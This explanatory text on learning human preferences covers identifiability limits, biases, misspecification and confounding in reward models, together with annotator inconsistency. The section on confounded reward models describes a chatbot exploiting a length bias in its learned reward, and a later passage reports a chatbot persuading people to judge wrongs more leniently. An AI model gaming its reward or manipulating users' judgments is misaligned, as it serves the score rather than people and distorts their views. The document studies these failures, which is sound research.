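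### Two questions with a fixed standard

Developers may want to know how much people disagree about a chatbot's response as well as how good it is on average. One approach gives each response a mean reward r and a spread s, and assumes that the rewards follow a normal distribution. The probability that response 1 beats response 2 is then

P(1 over 2) = Φ((r1 − r2) / √(s1² + s2²)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a model of this kind to detect hidden context. When they trained it only on comparisons of helpfulness, differences between responses accounted for 89% of the variation in reward, and the rest was spread within responses. The figure was 77% for harmlessness and only 53% when they combined the two kinds of comparison.

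Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, prove that comparisons alone do not identify these means and spreads. Adding the same constant to every mean leaves every probability unchanged, and so does multiplying all the means and spreads by the same positive number. A spread of 2 therefore does not by itself show how much people disagree. The drop from 89% to 53% stays the same, because neither change affects the share of variation that lies between responses. In practice, the data may determine even less. If two responses appear only in a comparison with each other, there is one probability from which to estimate two means and two spreads.

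To solve this, Fang and colleagues add two yes-or-no questions about each response, such as whether it is at least acceptable and whether it is good. They call these labels anchors. Each question corresponds to a fixed threshold on the reward scale, t1 for acceptable and t2 for good. Let q1 and q2 be the shares of people who answer yes, and let z1 and z2 be the values for which Φ(z1) = q1 and Φ(z2) = q2. Then

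s = (t2 − t1) / (z1 − z2) and r = t1 + s × z1.

Setting the thresholds t1 to 0 and t2 to 1 gives the scale a zero and a unit, which comparisons lack. If 84% of people find a response acceptable and 50% find it good, z1 is about 1 and z2 is 0, so the spread is 1 and the mean is 1. If only 69% find another response acceptable but 50% still find it good, z1 is about 0.5, so the spread is 2 and the mean is again 1. People like the two responses equally on average but disagree twice as much about the second.

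This only works if people mean the same thing by "acceptable". If Jonas has higher standards than Maria, they may answer differently even though they value the response equally, and the model will treat their different standards as disagreement about how good the response is. The same problem arose with the villagers who answered every care question one point higher.

Fang and colleagues created their anchor labels by applying two cutoffs to scores from an existing reward model or from language models acting as judges, rather than collecting labels from people. In one comparison, adding labels from the existing reward model raised accuracy on a standard test of reward models from 73.2% to 82.1%. Some of that gain may come from what the existing reward model had already learned, since the models without anchors didn't receive its scores. Giving those scores to an ordinary logistic reward model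 would be a fairer test of whether identifying the spread helps.

### Matching the data to the question

Which additional data are worth collecting depends on what someone wants to know. Each kind also needs an assumption that researchers should check.

| What comparisons leave open | Data that can settle it | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an option is good or merely better than another | A question with a fixed standard, such as "Is this acceptable?" | People apply the same standard |
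| Whether a person cares little or answers carelessly | Many timed answers from that person | Everyone's evidence is equally noisy, and reading speed doesn't distort the times |
| Whether a group is torn or firmly divided | Repeated answers from the same people | People don't just remember and repeat their first answer |
| Whether people are torn or have no opinion | An option to abstain | People with an opinion don't abstain to save effort |
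| Which option is a compromise | Rankings, or several linked comparisons per person | People rank the options by the same concerns they use to compare pairs |
| Which option has the highest average utility | Repeated or timed answers | Noise or thresholds are the same for everyone |
| How much people disagree about one response | Two threshold questions about it | Standards are shared and rewards are roughly normally distributed |

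None of these additions would correct a systematic error. If Maria consistently overestimates how long heavy drinkers survive after a transplant, more answers will make the estimate of her weight on drinking more precise, but the estimate will still understate how much she would count drinking against a patient if she knew the facts.

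## Why behaviour alone cannot separate goals from errors

A mistake about the facts, such as overestimating how long heavy drinkers survive, can affect Maria's choices as much as her goals do. The logistic rule can't represent such a mistake because it treats all errors as random, and psychologists have found many that aren't. To infer Maria's goals, a researcher must therefore also work out how she turns them into choices. We can't determine both from her choices alone, even if we know what she would do in every possible situation.

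### Three explanations for one choice

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a combination of two parts. The reward function gives every possible action in every situation a number for how much the person wants it. The planner is the process, rational or not, that turns these wants into actions. Together they produce the person's behaviour:

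planner(reward) = behaviour.

Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of inferring reward from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann make this task as easy as possible by assuming that the researcher knows a person's behaviour completely.

Suppose two patients are alike except that A has two children and B has none, and Maria chooses A. At least three pairs of a planner and a reward explain her choice.

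| Planner | Reward for choosing A | Reward for choosing B | What Maria chooses | What would serve her reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the higher reward | 1 | 0 | A | A |
| Anti-rational: picks the lower reward | −1 | 0 | A | B |
| Fixed: picks A whatever the reward | 0 | 0 | A | Either |

In the first pair, Maria wants the parent to have the kidney. In the second, she wants the childless patient to have it but does the opposite of what she wants. In the third, she has no preference and simply picks A. All three predict her choice perfectly, but a hospital system designed to give her what she wants would act differently under each.

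In Liu and colleagues' version of the logistic rule, a number k multiplies the difference in utility. Maria chooses A 73% of the time if the difference and k are both 1, and also if both are −1. We can reverse both signs for every pair of patients at once without changing her choice probabilities, so asking her about more patients can't show which signs are correct. Unlike changing the zero or the unit of utility, this change reverses Maria's ranking of the patients.

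Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward can fit any behaviour. Someone could claim that Maria wants kidneys to go to the heaviest drinkers, and pair this reward with a planner that ignores it and outputs whatever she does. Their result is a no-free-lunch theorem, meaning that no method can find the right answer without some prior assumption.

A result by Everitt and colleagues shows how badly an AI system could do if any reward could be the true one. Regret is the reward an agent misses by not acting as well as possible. Whatever the system does, its regret under some reward is at least half of the largest regret possible. Suppose one patient is worth 1 to Maria and the other −1, but we don't know which is which. A system that picks the wrong patient has a regret of 2. A system that tosses a coin gets 0 on average, so its expected regret is 1, and no other way of choosing has a lower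 worst-case regret.

### Why the simplest explanation isn't the intended one

Armstrong and Mindermann find that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when several theories fit their data, doesn't favour the pair of planner and goals we are looking for. This is so even though a planner that always does the opposite of what Maria wants looks needlessly complicated. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something.

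A planner and reward that together fit Maria's behaviour cannot be much simpler than the behaviour itself, because adding a short instruction to run the planner on the reward reproduces it. If the shortest program for her behaviour is a million bits long, the shortest program for any fitting pair must be about that long or longer.

Some useless pairs come very close to this minimum. Given the program for Maria's behaviour, a few more instructions are enough to build any of these:

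- a planner that outputs her behaviour, with a reward of 0 for everything;
- a planner that picks whatever has the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever Maria would do and 0 for everything else;
- a planner that picks whatever has the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever Maria would do and 0 for everything else.

Armstrong and Mindermann call these pairs degenerate. Under the second pair, every slip counts as a goal, so if Maria accidentally clicks on the wrong patient, we would have to conclude that she wanted to click on that patient.

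The intended pair, which separates her goals from her errors in a way that people would find reasonable, is probably longer because it has to contain much more detail about human biases. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of the planner would have to specify how strong this effect is for each person, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

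Armstrong and Mindermann argue that specifying the intended pair takes extra information, because Maria's behaviour includes all these effects but doesn't show which are errors. They also point out that people disagree about which effects count as errors. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently. In Slovic and Tversky's study of the Allais paradox, a well-known puzzle about gambles, participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The claim that extra information is needed is still a conjecture. A short rule for separating errors from goals would refute it, and the best evidence that no such rule exists is that nobody has found one.

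The case against simplicity holds even if the conjecture is false. Reversing both the reward in the intended pair and the planner's response to it gives a pair with exactly the opposite goals that fits Maria's behaviour equally well. The reversed pair needs only a few more instructions, so it is almost as simple as the intended pair, however simple that is.

### How much depends on the assumptions

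Even a small difference in simplicity could matter. The standard way of turning simplicity into probability halves a theory's probability for each extra bit, so a pair that needs ten more bits starts out about a thousand times less likely. If the reversed pair needed ten more bits, they would come from the programming language, which might have a shorter instruction for "pick the highest" than for "pick the lowest". They would contain no information about Maria, so they would not justify dismissing the reversed pair.

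The choice of language can affect the result much more than this. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that someone could design a language in which the intended pair is written as the single symbol 0 and every other pair needs an enormous program. They exclude such languages by requiring that basic operations, such as reversing a sign, take only short programs. That seems fair, since designing such a language would require already knowing the intended pair.

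Other measures of simplicity don't seem to help either. Penalising programs that take a long time to run still leaves degenerate pairs among the simplest. Limiting the complexity of the reward alone favours the reward of 0, while limiting the complexity of the planner alone favours the planner that picks the highest immediate reward. Requiring the two to be equally complex would rule out all three degenerate pairs, but Armstrong and Mindermann expect that others could be built by dividing the behaviour arbitrarily between planner and reward.

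Much more depends on which planners we allow. The theorem allows every conceivable planner, including ones that nobody would seriously use to describe a person. If we require planners to respond to the reward, we exclude the fixed planner. If we also require that raising an option's reward never makes it less likely to be chosen, we exclude the anti-rational planner. But the planner that picks the highest immediate reward meets both requirements, so the pair in which Maria never makes a mistake remains possible. To exclude that pair, we have to specify which mistakes people make.

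### What knowledge of psychology adds

Psychologists know that people misjudge probabilities, give in to temptation and click on the wrong button, and that hardly anyone consistently does the opposite of what they want. A reasonable reply to the theorem is that this knowledge leaves only a few plausible planners.

Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people routinely judge what others want and often agree about it. They argue that people can do this only because they share normative assumptions, which are assumptions that don't come from observing behaviour. Examples in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) include the assumptions that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry and not enjoying it, and that moral values matter more than matters of taste.

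Psychologists could not have learned which choices are errors from observation alone. Suppose Maria picks patient B, says "that was a mistake" and switches to A. Her words are also behaviour, and an anti-rational planner could have produced them. We count them as evidence of an error because we assume that people's sincere statements usually agree with their goals. This is an excellent assumption, but we could not have established it by watching Maria without making another assumption of the same kind.

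So the theorem gives us no reason to suspect that Maria secretly hates parents. It matters in practice when people's shared assumptions don't settle what someone values, as in many moral dilemmas. Some people are reluctant to push a man off a footbridge even to save five others. One researcher may call this a bias towards inaction that distorts their concern for saving lives, while another may call it a value. Both can predict the same answers, and even a very good psychological theory of how the reluctance arises wouldn't settle which of them is right.

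Persuasion raises the same problem. Teng and colleagues' chatbot talked people into judging minor wrongs more leniently. It may have changed what these people wanted, or it may have interfered with their judgment without changing what they wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann show that both descriptions can fit everything a person does before and after such an intervention.

Information about a person's internal reasoning could help separate goals from errors. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who has a strong hand and matches a confident bet from her opponent, Bob. She may want to win money and expect to win because of her cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and expect to lose because he seems confident. If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether she calculated her chances from her cards or from Bob's manner. But we would have to know what the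 quantities in her program stood for, which is much harder to establish for a human brain.

Ignoring the difference between goals and errors can make people worse off. Gorman and Armstrong simulated 150 users of a video site, each with five preferences and five weaknesses, such as a weakness for cliffhangers. One system had access to both and picked the video each user was most likely to finish. Users finished its picks about 77% of the time, compared with 46% for a system that picked the video each user would like best. On a scale where 0 is the value of doing something else instead, the first system's users scored about −2.4 and the second's about +3. The size of this gap depends on the simulation's invented numbers, but a system that treats every finished video as a satisfied preference would make the same mistake with real users.

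### Temptation and false beliefs

One way to supply the missing assumptions is to describe particular human errors in advance and infer from the data which of them a person makes. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) does this for false beliefs and temptation. It models temptation with hyperbolic discounting, which divides the utility of something d days away by 1 + kd, where a larger k means more impatience. If k is 1, a person prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, because the $110 counts as only $55. But the same person prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because these count as about $3.44 and $3.23. On day 30, they change their mind and take the $100.

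In an example from Evans and colleagues, a person walks through a small town to find lunch. The shortest way to a vegetarian café goes past a doughnut shop. Someone they call naive doesn't foresee the temptation, so she sets off for the café and ends up in the doughnut shop. A sophisticated person knows she would give in and takes a longer route. Neither path makes sense for someone who simply wants doughnuts, since there is a closer doughnut shop.

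The program calculates the probability of many combinations of preferences, beliefs, impatience and random error, given the person's path. In one test, the person ate doughnuts on two days and took the long route to the café on a third. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café. A version that did not model temptation inferred that the person preferred doughnuts, and could explain the trip to the café only as random error.

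Fifty people saw the same three trips, and 27 of them (54%) thought that the person preferred the café. Evans and colleagues count this as agreement with the program, though a majority this small could be due to chance. Even so, people who simply counted visits would have favoured doughnuts. Another 40 people explained a long route to the café in their own words. Fewer of them suggested avoiding temptation than suggested a preference or a false belief, such as not knowing that the noodle shop was closed. The program also ranked avoiding temptation below those two explanations.

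The method assumes that people discount hyperbolically, update their beliefs correctly and otherwise make only random errors. Under these assumptions, it infers a range of possible preferences with a probability for each, and often several explanations remain plausible. It also defines what the person really prefers as the option with more utility before discounting, so giving in to temptation counts as an error. Someone who thinks life is for enjoying doughnuts could reject that definition, and the three trips would not prove them wrong.

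### What people judge when they compare behaviour

Researchers can also ask people to judge behaviour instead of watching them act. In some studies, a person sees two short clips of a robot or game character and picks the one they prefer. The usual method assumes that people add up the rewards in each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) argue in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that people instead judge how good the decisions were.

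Suppose a robot loses 1 point for every step it takes and starts five steps from its goal. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in the other it takes two steps away. Both clips have a total of −2, so the usual method predicts that people won't mind which they get. Knox and colleagues score each clip by its regret:

regret = best possible total from the start − (rewards in the clip + best possible total from the end).

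The best possible total from the start is −5. The first clip ends three steps from the goal, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The second ends seven steps away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. People who judge by regret will prefer the first clip.

Knox and colleagues prove that if people judge clips by regret, unlimited comparisons between clips identify a reward with the same best behaviour as the true one. If people only add up the rewards in each clip, the comparisons may not identify such a reward. For example, adding 2 points to every step would turn a loss of 1 per step into a gain of 1, so the robot would do best by never reaching its goal. Yet every comparison between clips of the same length would come out as before.

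Knox and colleagues taught people a delivery game with known payoffs and collected 1,812 comparisons from 50 of them. The regret model gave people's answers a typical probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for the model that adds up rewards and 50% for guessing. (These figures come from average log losses of 0.57, 0.62 and 0.69.) The improvement was small, and much of what people chose remained unexplained. With enough comparisons, both models produced near-optimal play, but the regret model more often did so with fewer.

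The researchers excluded participants who preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding it, reasoning that they had misunderstood the game or weren't paying attention. That was sensible because participants were told to maximise their earnings, and a collision cost $50. In a survey about kidneys, respondents aren't given a goal, so researchers who exclude strange answers are deciding which values are possible.

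The regret model assumes that people can recognise the best behaviour when they see it. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) shows what goes wrong when they can't. A person wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly and compares one step to the left with two steps to the right. The treasure is to the right, but the person wrongly believes that the robot can leave the grid on the left and reappear on the right. The distances below are invented.

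| | One step left | Two steps right |
|---|---|---|
| Steps taken in the clip | 1 | 2 |
| Further steps to the treasure, in fact | 6 | 3 |
| Further steps to the treasure, as the person believes | 2 | 3 |
| Total, in fact | 7 | 5 |
| Total, as the person believes | 3 | 5 |

The person prefers the step to the left because of a false belief about the grid. If a learner is given the correct grid and assumes that the person knows it too, it will wrongly infer that the person wants the robot at the left edge.

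Marklund and Van Roy instead score a clip by the rewards in it plus the person's own forecast of what will follow, which may be wrong. If two clips end in the same place, the forecast is the same for both and cancels out, so the person's choice depends only on the rewards. Once the learner knows the rewards, it can infer the forecasts from comparisons between clips with different endings. It can therefore separate goals from beliefs without knowing in advance what the person believes.

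The separation depends on two main assumptions. People's preferences between complete futures must follow from some reward, and they must prefer one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine will come after it. Marklund and Van Roy also assume that the reward depends only on things the learner can observe. None of the models they compare can recover the right goals if people judge by regret and have false beliefs.

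The tests of the method used only simulated people. Two of these shared a goal on a grid of 25 squares, but one wrongly believed that the robot could pass through walls. The method recovered the same reward from both, although it needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Using only clips that ended in the same place made learning faster. Knox and colleagues' study can't show whether real people forecast in this way, because the training gave participants fairly accurate beliefs about the game.

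A kidney study can use the same idea by listing on the form how many years each patient would gain. Maria then has less need to guess how long heavy drinkers survive, so her choices are better evidence of what she thinks of drinking itself, provided she believes the form.

### When the assumed planner is slightly wrong

Each of these methods simplifies how people decide, so its planner will be at least slightly wrong. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works out when this is harmless. The paper calls a planner robust to an error if the learner still learns a reward equivalent to the true one. Two rewards are equivalent in the stricter sense if they rank all possible ways of behaving in the same order, and in the looser sense if they agree about which behaviour is best.

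Skalse and Abate prove that an error in the assumed planner is harmless exactly when that planner, given some equivalent reward, would have produced the person's actual behaviour. For example, a researcher who thinks Maria's choices are twice as noisy as they are will only double all her utilities, which is harmless.

Now suppose Maria cares only about years of life, but she thinks a heavy drinker will gain 20 years when he will gain only 10. The form doesn't list survival. A researcher who assumes that she knows the facts will see her treat this man as equal to a non-drinker who would gain 20 years. Under that assumed planner, the researcher can explain her choices only if heavy drinking is worth as much to her as 10 years of life. A hospital system with accurate survival figures and this reward would give the kidney to the heavy drinker over a non-drinker who would gain 15 years, although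 Maria would want the opposite if she knew the facts. The model fits her choices perfectly in both examples, so the researcher can't tell from the fit which kind of error it contains.

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) shows that, in the worst case, an arbitrarily small error in the planner can lead to an error in the reward that is more than half the largest possible. The paper measures the planner's error by the divergence between its predicted probabilities and the real ones, and the reward's error by squared distance. But the proof relies on an artificial person whose behaviour differs from the model's predictions at exactly the actions in the dataset, which Hong and colleagues think is unlikely in practice.

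Their second result is more encouraging. It assumes that behaviour responds smoothly to the reward, so that, for instance, making chocolate more rewarding never leads someone who already prefers it to choose vanilla. Then

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × average divergence,

where c is larger when behaviour depends more sharply on the reward. Halving the divergence halves this limit, so better psychology should lead to better estimates of what people want. In simple grid worlds and a game about landing a spacecraft, small errors in the planner did not lead to large errors in the reward. This was true for simulated biases and for one derived from real people's play.

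A small bias in someone's choices can still distort the inferred weight enough to matter. Suppose Maria gives no weight to whether a patient has a child, but some bias makes her choose the parent 60% of the time when the model would predict 50%. The divergence is about 0.02. For weights in this range c is about 0.2, so the squared error is at most about 0.2 and the error at most about 0.45. The logistic rule would give having a child a weight of ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. That is nearly as much as the 0.5 in the first kidney example, and it would look like a moderate concern for parents.

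Researchers also can't calculate this limit from behaviour alone. To find the divergence, they would have to compare Maria's real choices with what the planner predicts for someone with her true reward, which is what they are trying to find. Hong and colleagues also assume that only one reward fits best when the planner is right. Their result therefore applies after someone has chosen a planner close to the true one, and it can't help researchers choose between the rational and anti-rational planners. They cite Shah and colleagues (2019), who tried to learn people's biases from their behaviour on similar tasks and concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge.

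### Plans that change with time

Sometimes even knowing the right planner isn't enough to separate goals from errors. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of a person considering joining a gym. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising −16, and the benefits that follow 30. She discounts hyperbolically, so a reward one step away counts for half and a reward two steps away for a third. At home, she values the whole plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so she wants to join. At the gym, she values exercising at −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she would rather go home.

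If she foresees this, she won't join. She also won't join if the benefits are worth only 10 to her, because then the plan looks bad from the start. She stays at home either way, but in the first case she might be grateful to a friend who made her go, while in the second she would only be annoyed.

Someone who sometimes joins by chance would reveal more about her reward, since how often she joins depends on how much she wants the benefits. However, Skalse and Abate prove that even when people choose with some randomness, their behaviour generally doesn't contain enough information to identify the best course of action. This holds for every kind of discounting except exponential, which reduces a reward's value by the same proportion for each step of delay. Exponential discounting is also the only kind that never makes people change their plans merely because time has passed, and much research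 suggests that people don't discount that way.

A person may prefer exercising when she is at home but prefer leaving once she is at the gym. Even a complete record of her reward would not determine what is best for her, so a helper would still have to decide which preference counts. It could ask her which one she stands by, but that assumes her answer should count for more than what she does at the gym.

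## What confounded preferences do to a reward model

A confound that is harmless in a forecast can do a lot of damage once a system uses the forecast to choose what to do. Suppose people compare a chatbot's answers to factual questions and always prefer a correct answer to a wrong one. The answers are 100 to 500 words long, and the longer ones are more often correct. A developer fits a reward model that gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0.1 points for every 100 words. The points for length are a mistake, because people don't care about length. But the longest wrong answer scores 0.5 and the shortest correct one scores 1.1, so the model still predicts every choice between a correct answer and a wrong one, even in new data of the same kind.

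The developer then trains the chatbot to write answers that score high. Writing more words is easier than getting more answers right, so the answers grow longer, and some eventually reach 2,000 words. A wrong answer of that length scores 2.0, while a correct answer of 300 words scores 1.3. The original comparisons contained no answer long enough to expose this mistake.

The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* warns that a chatbot trained only to maximise a learned reward may exploit its weaknesses without serving people any better. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty, so that training maximises

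expected reward − τ × distance from the original chatbot.

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the probabilities of different answers have moved. A larger τ keeps the chatbot closer to where it started. If the original chatbot almost never wrote 2,000 words, the penalty will keep such answers rare. But the reward model still scores longer answers higher, so the chatbot will still drift towards them. The penalty also limits real improvements.

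### Causal confusion

Researchers call this kind of mistake causal confusion. The model has learned a feature that accompanies what people want, instead of learning what they want. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) gave an early demonstration in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. On several standard control tasks, they trained reward models that predicted held-out preferences with very little error. Systems trained on those rewards then moved into situations unlike those in the comparisons, where they scored high on the learned reward but low on the true one. Irrelevant features and noisy preferences both made this more likely.

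In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) later tried to separate the two kinds of feature by also using people's reasons for their choices, such as "avoids collisions". The same reason can apply to several tasks, so a robot can reuse what it learned from one task in another. When the misleading correlations changed, their method predicted preferences up to 1.5 times as accurately as the methods they compared it with.

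*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) trains the reward model on edited answers. A language model lists the qualities that should matter, then edits answers to change one quality at a time. The reward model also trains on pairs that differ only in ways that shouldn't matter, which count as ties. The method raised average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, by up to 5.4%. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) takes a third approach and divides the model's internal description of an answer in two, so that features such as length and style can't affect the reward.

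All three methods require someone to decide what should matter. If Maria likes long answers because they explain their reasoning, a method that treats length as irrelevant will remove part of what she wants. We can't tell from her choices alone why she prefers long answers, just as we can't separate her goals from her errors. Asking for her reasons helps if she didn't make them up after choosing.

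### When people write their own prompts

A confound can also arise when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answers. Many companies collect preferences this way, by asking chatbot users to pick between two answers to their own prompts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that the user's aims then influence both the prompt and the preference. A doctor is more likely than other users to ask about a rare disease, which brings up answers full of technical terms, and is also more likely to prefer such answers. A reward model trained on these choices may learn that people who ask about rare diseases want technical language, and then score technical answers highly even when the user is a frightened patient.

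Observed choices can show how people would choose in other cases if two conditions hold. First, no unmeasured factor can influence both the prompts people see and the answers they prefer. Second, every kind of user must have some chance of judging every kind of prompt, a condition called overlap. If only doctors ask certain questions, for example, the data contain nothing about how patients would judge the answers.

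Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this on the dataset, mentioned earlier, that combines some annotators' judgments of helpfulness with others' judgments of harmlessness. The first group mostly wrote requests for help, while the second wrote prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues had already added artificial labels for the missing combinations, such as how someone who cares about helpfulness would judge answers to a provocative prompt. With these labels, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar could vary the strength of the confounding, which they measured as

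ρ = the probability that the type of prompt matches the user's aim.

At ρ = 1, people judge only prompts that match their aim, as in the original data. At ρ = 0.5, the type of prompt is unrelated to the aim. The experiment used six training sets of 30,000 comparisons with different values of ρ. Three models were trained on each set, and all three were given the user's aim.

- The base model receives the aim as one more input alongside the text.
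- The multihead model first builds a description of the text without using the aim, then passes it to a separate scoring unit for each aim.
- The adversarial model adds a second network that tries to guess the aim from the description. Training penalises descriptions that make this guess easy, which should remove information about the type of prompt.

The table shows how often each model predicted the preferred answer on new prompts. The first three columns of results are for prompts that did not match the user's aim.

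| ρ in training | Base, mismatched | Multihead, mismatched | Adversarial, mismatched | Adversarial, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% | 66.3% |
| 0.8 | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% | 67.9% |
| 0.9 | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% | 68.4% |
| 1.0 | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% | 68.4% |

With complete confounding, none of the models does much better on mismatched prompts than the 50% expected from guessing, and the two more complex designs do slightly worse than the simple one. Once a tenth of the training prompts are mismatched, the adversarial model reaches 58.9%. So a better design can make better use of a little overlap, but it can't make up for having none.

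Accuracy on matched prompts (last column) rises as the confounding gets stronger, so a developer could easily miss the problem. At ρ = 1, test data from the same source as the training data would contain only matched prompts, and a developer using it would conclude that the most confounded dataset had produced one of the best models.

The experiment probably makes the problem look easier than it is, because the models were given each user's aim, which a company usually has to guess. The labels for mismatched prompts were also artificial, so the results show how these models handle confounding but not how real people would judge the missing cases.

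Kobalczyk and van der Schaar regard randomly assigned prompts as the gold standard. Random assignment breaks the link between what people want and what they ask, although people with different aims will still prefer different answers. They don't consider one drawback, that more people will have to judge answers to questions they would never ask. A patient comparing two technical answers about a rare disease may have no opinion on either, so the patient's choice would be a non-attitude. It may therefore be best to use mostly people's own prompts, assign some others at random, and let people say "I can't judge".

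Overlap matters for the features of answers too. In a second experiment, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar built comparisons in which the better answer depended one quarter on truthfulness and three quarters on how well it followed instructions. If one answer is better in both respects, the choice reveals nothing about how much each counts. Only pairs in which the two respects conflict can reveal that. If the differences between answers follow a normal distribution and correlate at r, the share of such pairs is

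1/2 − arcsin(r) / π.

Two attributes favor different answers in 50% of pairs when they are uncorrelated, 30% when their correlation is 0.6, and 14% when it is 0.9. As the correlation in the training data rose from 0 to 0.9, the reward model's accuracy fell only from 69.3% to 67.6% on ordinary test pairs, but from 64.5% to 57.8% on pairs where the attributes conflict. The correlation in the full source dataset is 0.63, so real training data can have few pairs that help a model tell the attributes apart. Developers could create more by writing pairs of answers that differ in only one respect.

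### Conflicting ratings of similar prompts

Even well-chosen prompts are of little use if people's answers don't express preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should check that answers express preferences before deciding how to combine them, and they sort answers into four types.

| Type of answer | Where it comes from | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person has no preference on the matter | Exclude it or give it less weight |
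| Constructed preference | The person weighs whatever stands out at that moment | Improve the question and interpret the answer with caution |
| Measurement artefact | The person is confused or inattentive, or the task is faulty | Fix the task or screen the annotators |
| Genuine preference | The person has a real attitude, perhaps still unsettled | Train on it and represent disagreement between people |

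They looked for such answers in two datasets. In PRISM, people scored answers from many language models, and in PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were, from 0 to 100. A program measured how similar the prompts were in meaning, with 1 as a perfect match. The researchers kept pairs that the same person had rated, with a similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms. They called a pair inconsistent if its two scores were at least 15 points apart, as they were in 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

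Some of the examples are hard to explain as preferences. One person scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another scored a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 for harm, and a very similar request in different words at 0.

The overall percentages are much less convincing. In PRISM, 135 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 had identical answers. In the other pairs, people scored different answers differently, which is not in itself inconsistent. To calculate a retest rate from the 65, we would also need to know how many identical answers got similar scores both times.

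Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the median person in PRISM was inconsistent on 56.4% of similar pairs. That is close to the 54.9% they found in a much larger pool of 43,933 pairs selected only for having similar prompts. People in PRISM often scored several models' answers to one question, so many of these pairs probably compare different answers too.

The clearest evidence in PRISM is 44 cases in which the prompt, the answer and the model were all the same. The researchers classified 25 of them as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. All 18 inconsistencies about greetings and thanks were classified as non-attitudes, and the researchers cite this strong link between content and type as support for their scheme. That support is partly circular, because they used the content to decide the type. Only four of the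 44 cases involved ethical or political content, so they provide very little evidence about values.

The PluriHarms figure comes from just seven pairs of prompts. The researchers judged three of these pairs to be equivalent. In each of the other four, they expected people to rate one prompt as more harmful, for example because it asked for more graphic cruelty. A large difference in the expected direction still counted as an inconsistency in the 35.7%. Their more detailed results imply that about 106 of the 240 inconsistencies, almost half, were differences in the direction the researchers expected.

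The three equivalent pairs are more informative. In 16.7% of cases, people rated the two prompts more than 30 points apart. This happened 5% of the time for the pair about the education of bank executives, 22% for the pair about software security and 24% for the pair about the reactor. Even these prompts may not be fully equivalent. The first reactor prompt asks how to override the controls while "ignoring alarms", but the second asks for a plan to maximise power output, which could sound less like sabotage. Without repeats of identical prompts, we also don't know how many of the differences would have appeared with no change in wording.

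### Strict raters and consistent raters

The most striking result is that filtering out inconsistent people changed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The measure of inconsistency behind this result is different, however. For each person, Ghafouri and colleagues grouped prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated

inconsistency ratio = variance of ratings within a theme / expected variance in random sets of that person's ratings.

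A low ratio means that an annotator gives similar ratings to prompts on the same theme. The half of the annotators with lower ratios rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average, and the ratio correlated with the average harm rating at −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that unstable judgments tend to be lenient.

But the ratio doesn't measure whether people repeat their answers. Suppose Maria and Jonas rate ten prompts, five of which are about self-harm and range from mild to severe. Maria gives 100 to all five and 0 to the rest. Jonas gives 100 to the two most severe and 0 to the other eight. Each would give the same ratings again tomorrow. Maria's ratio is 0 because her ratings don't vary within the theme, while Jonas's is about 1.7 because he distinguishes between severe and mild prompts. The ratio makes Maria look more consistent than Jonas, but she is only stricter, with an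 average rating of 50 compared with his 20.

A scale that stops at 100 can strengthen this link. Someone whose ratings on a theme average 90 can have a standard deviation of at most 30, while someone who averages 50 can have one as high as 50. Dividing by each person's overall variation corrects for part of this, but fails for people like Maria, whose high ratings all fall within one theme. Some of the lenient annotators may really have answered carelessly. To find out, researchers would have to repeat some prompts and check whether people with high ratios contradict themselves more often.

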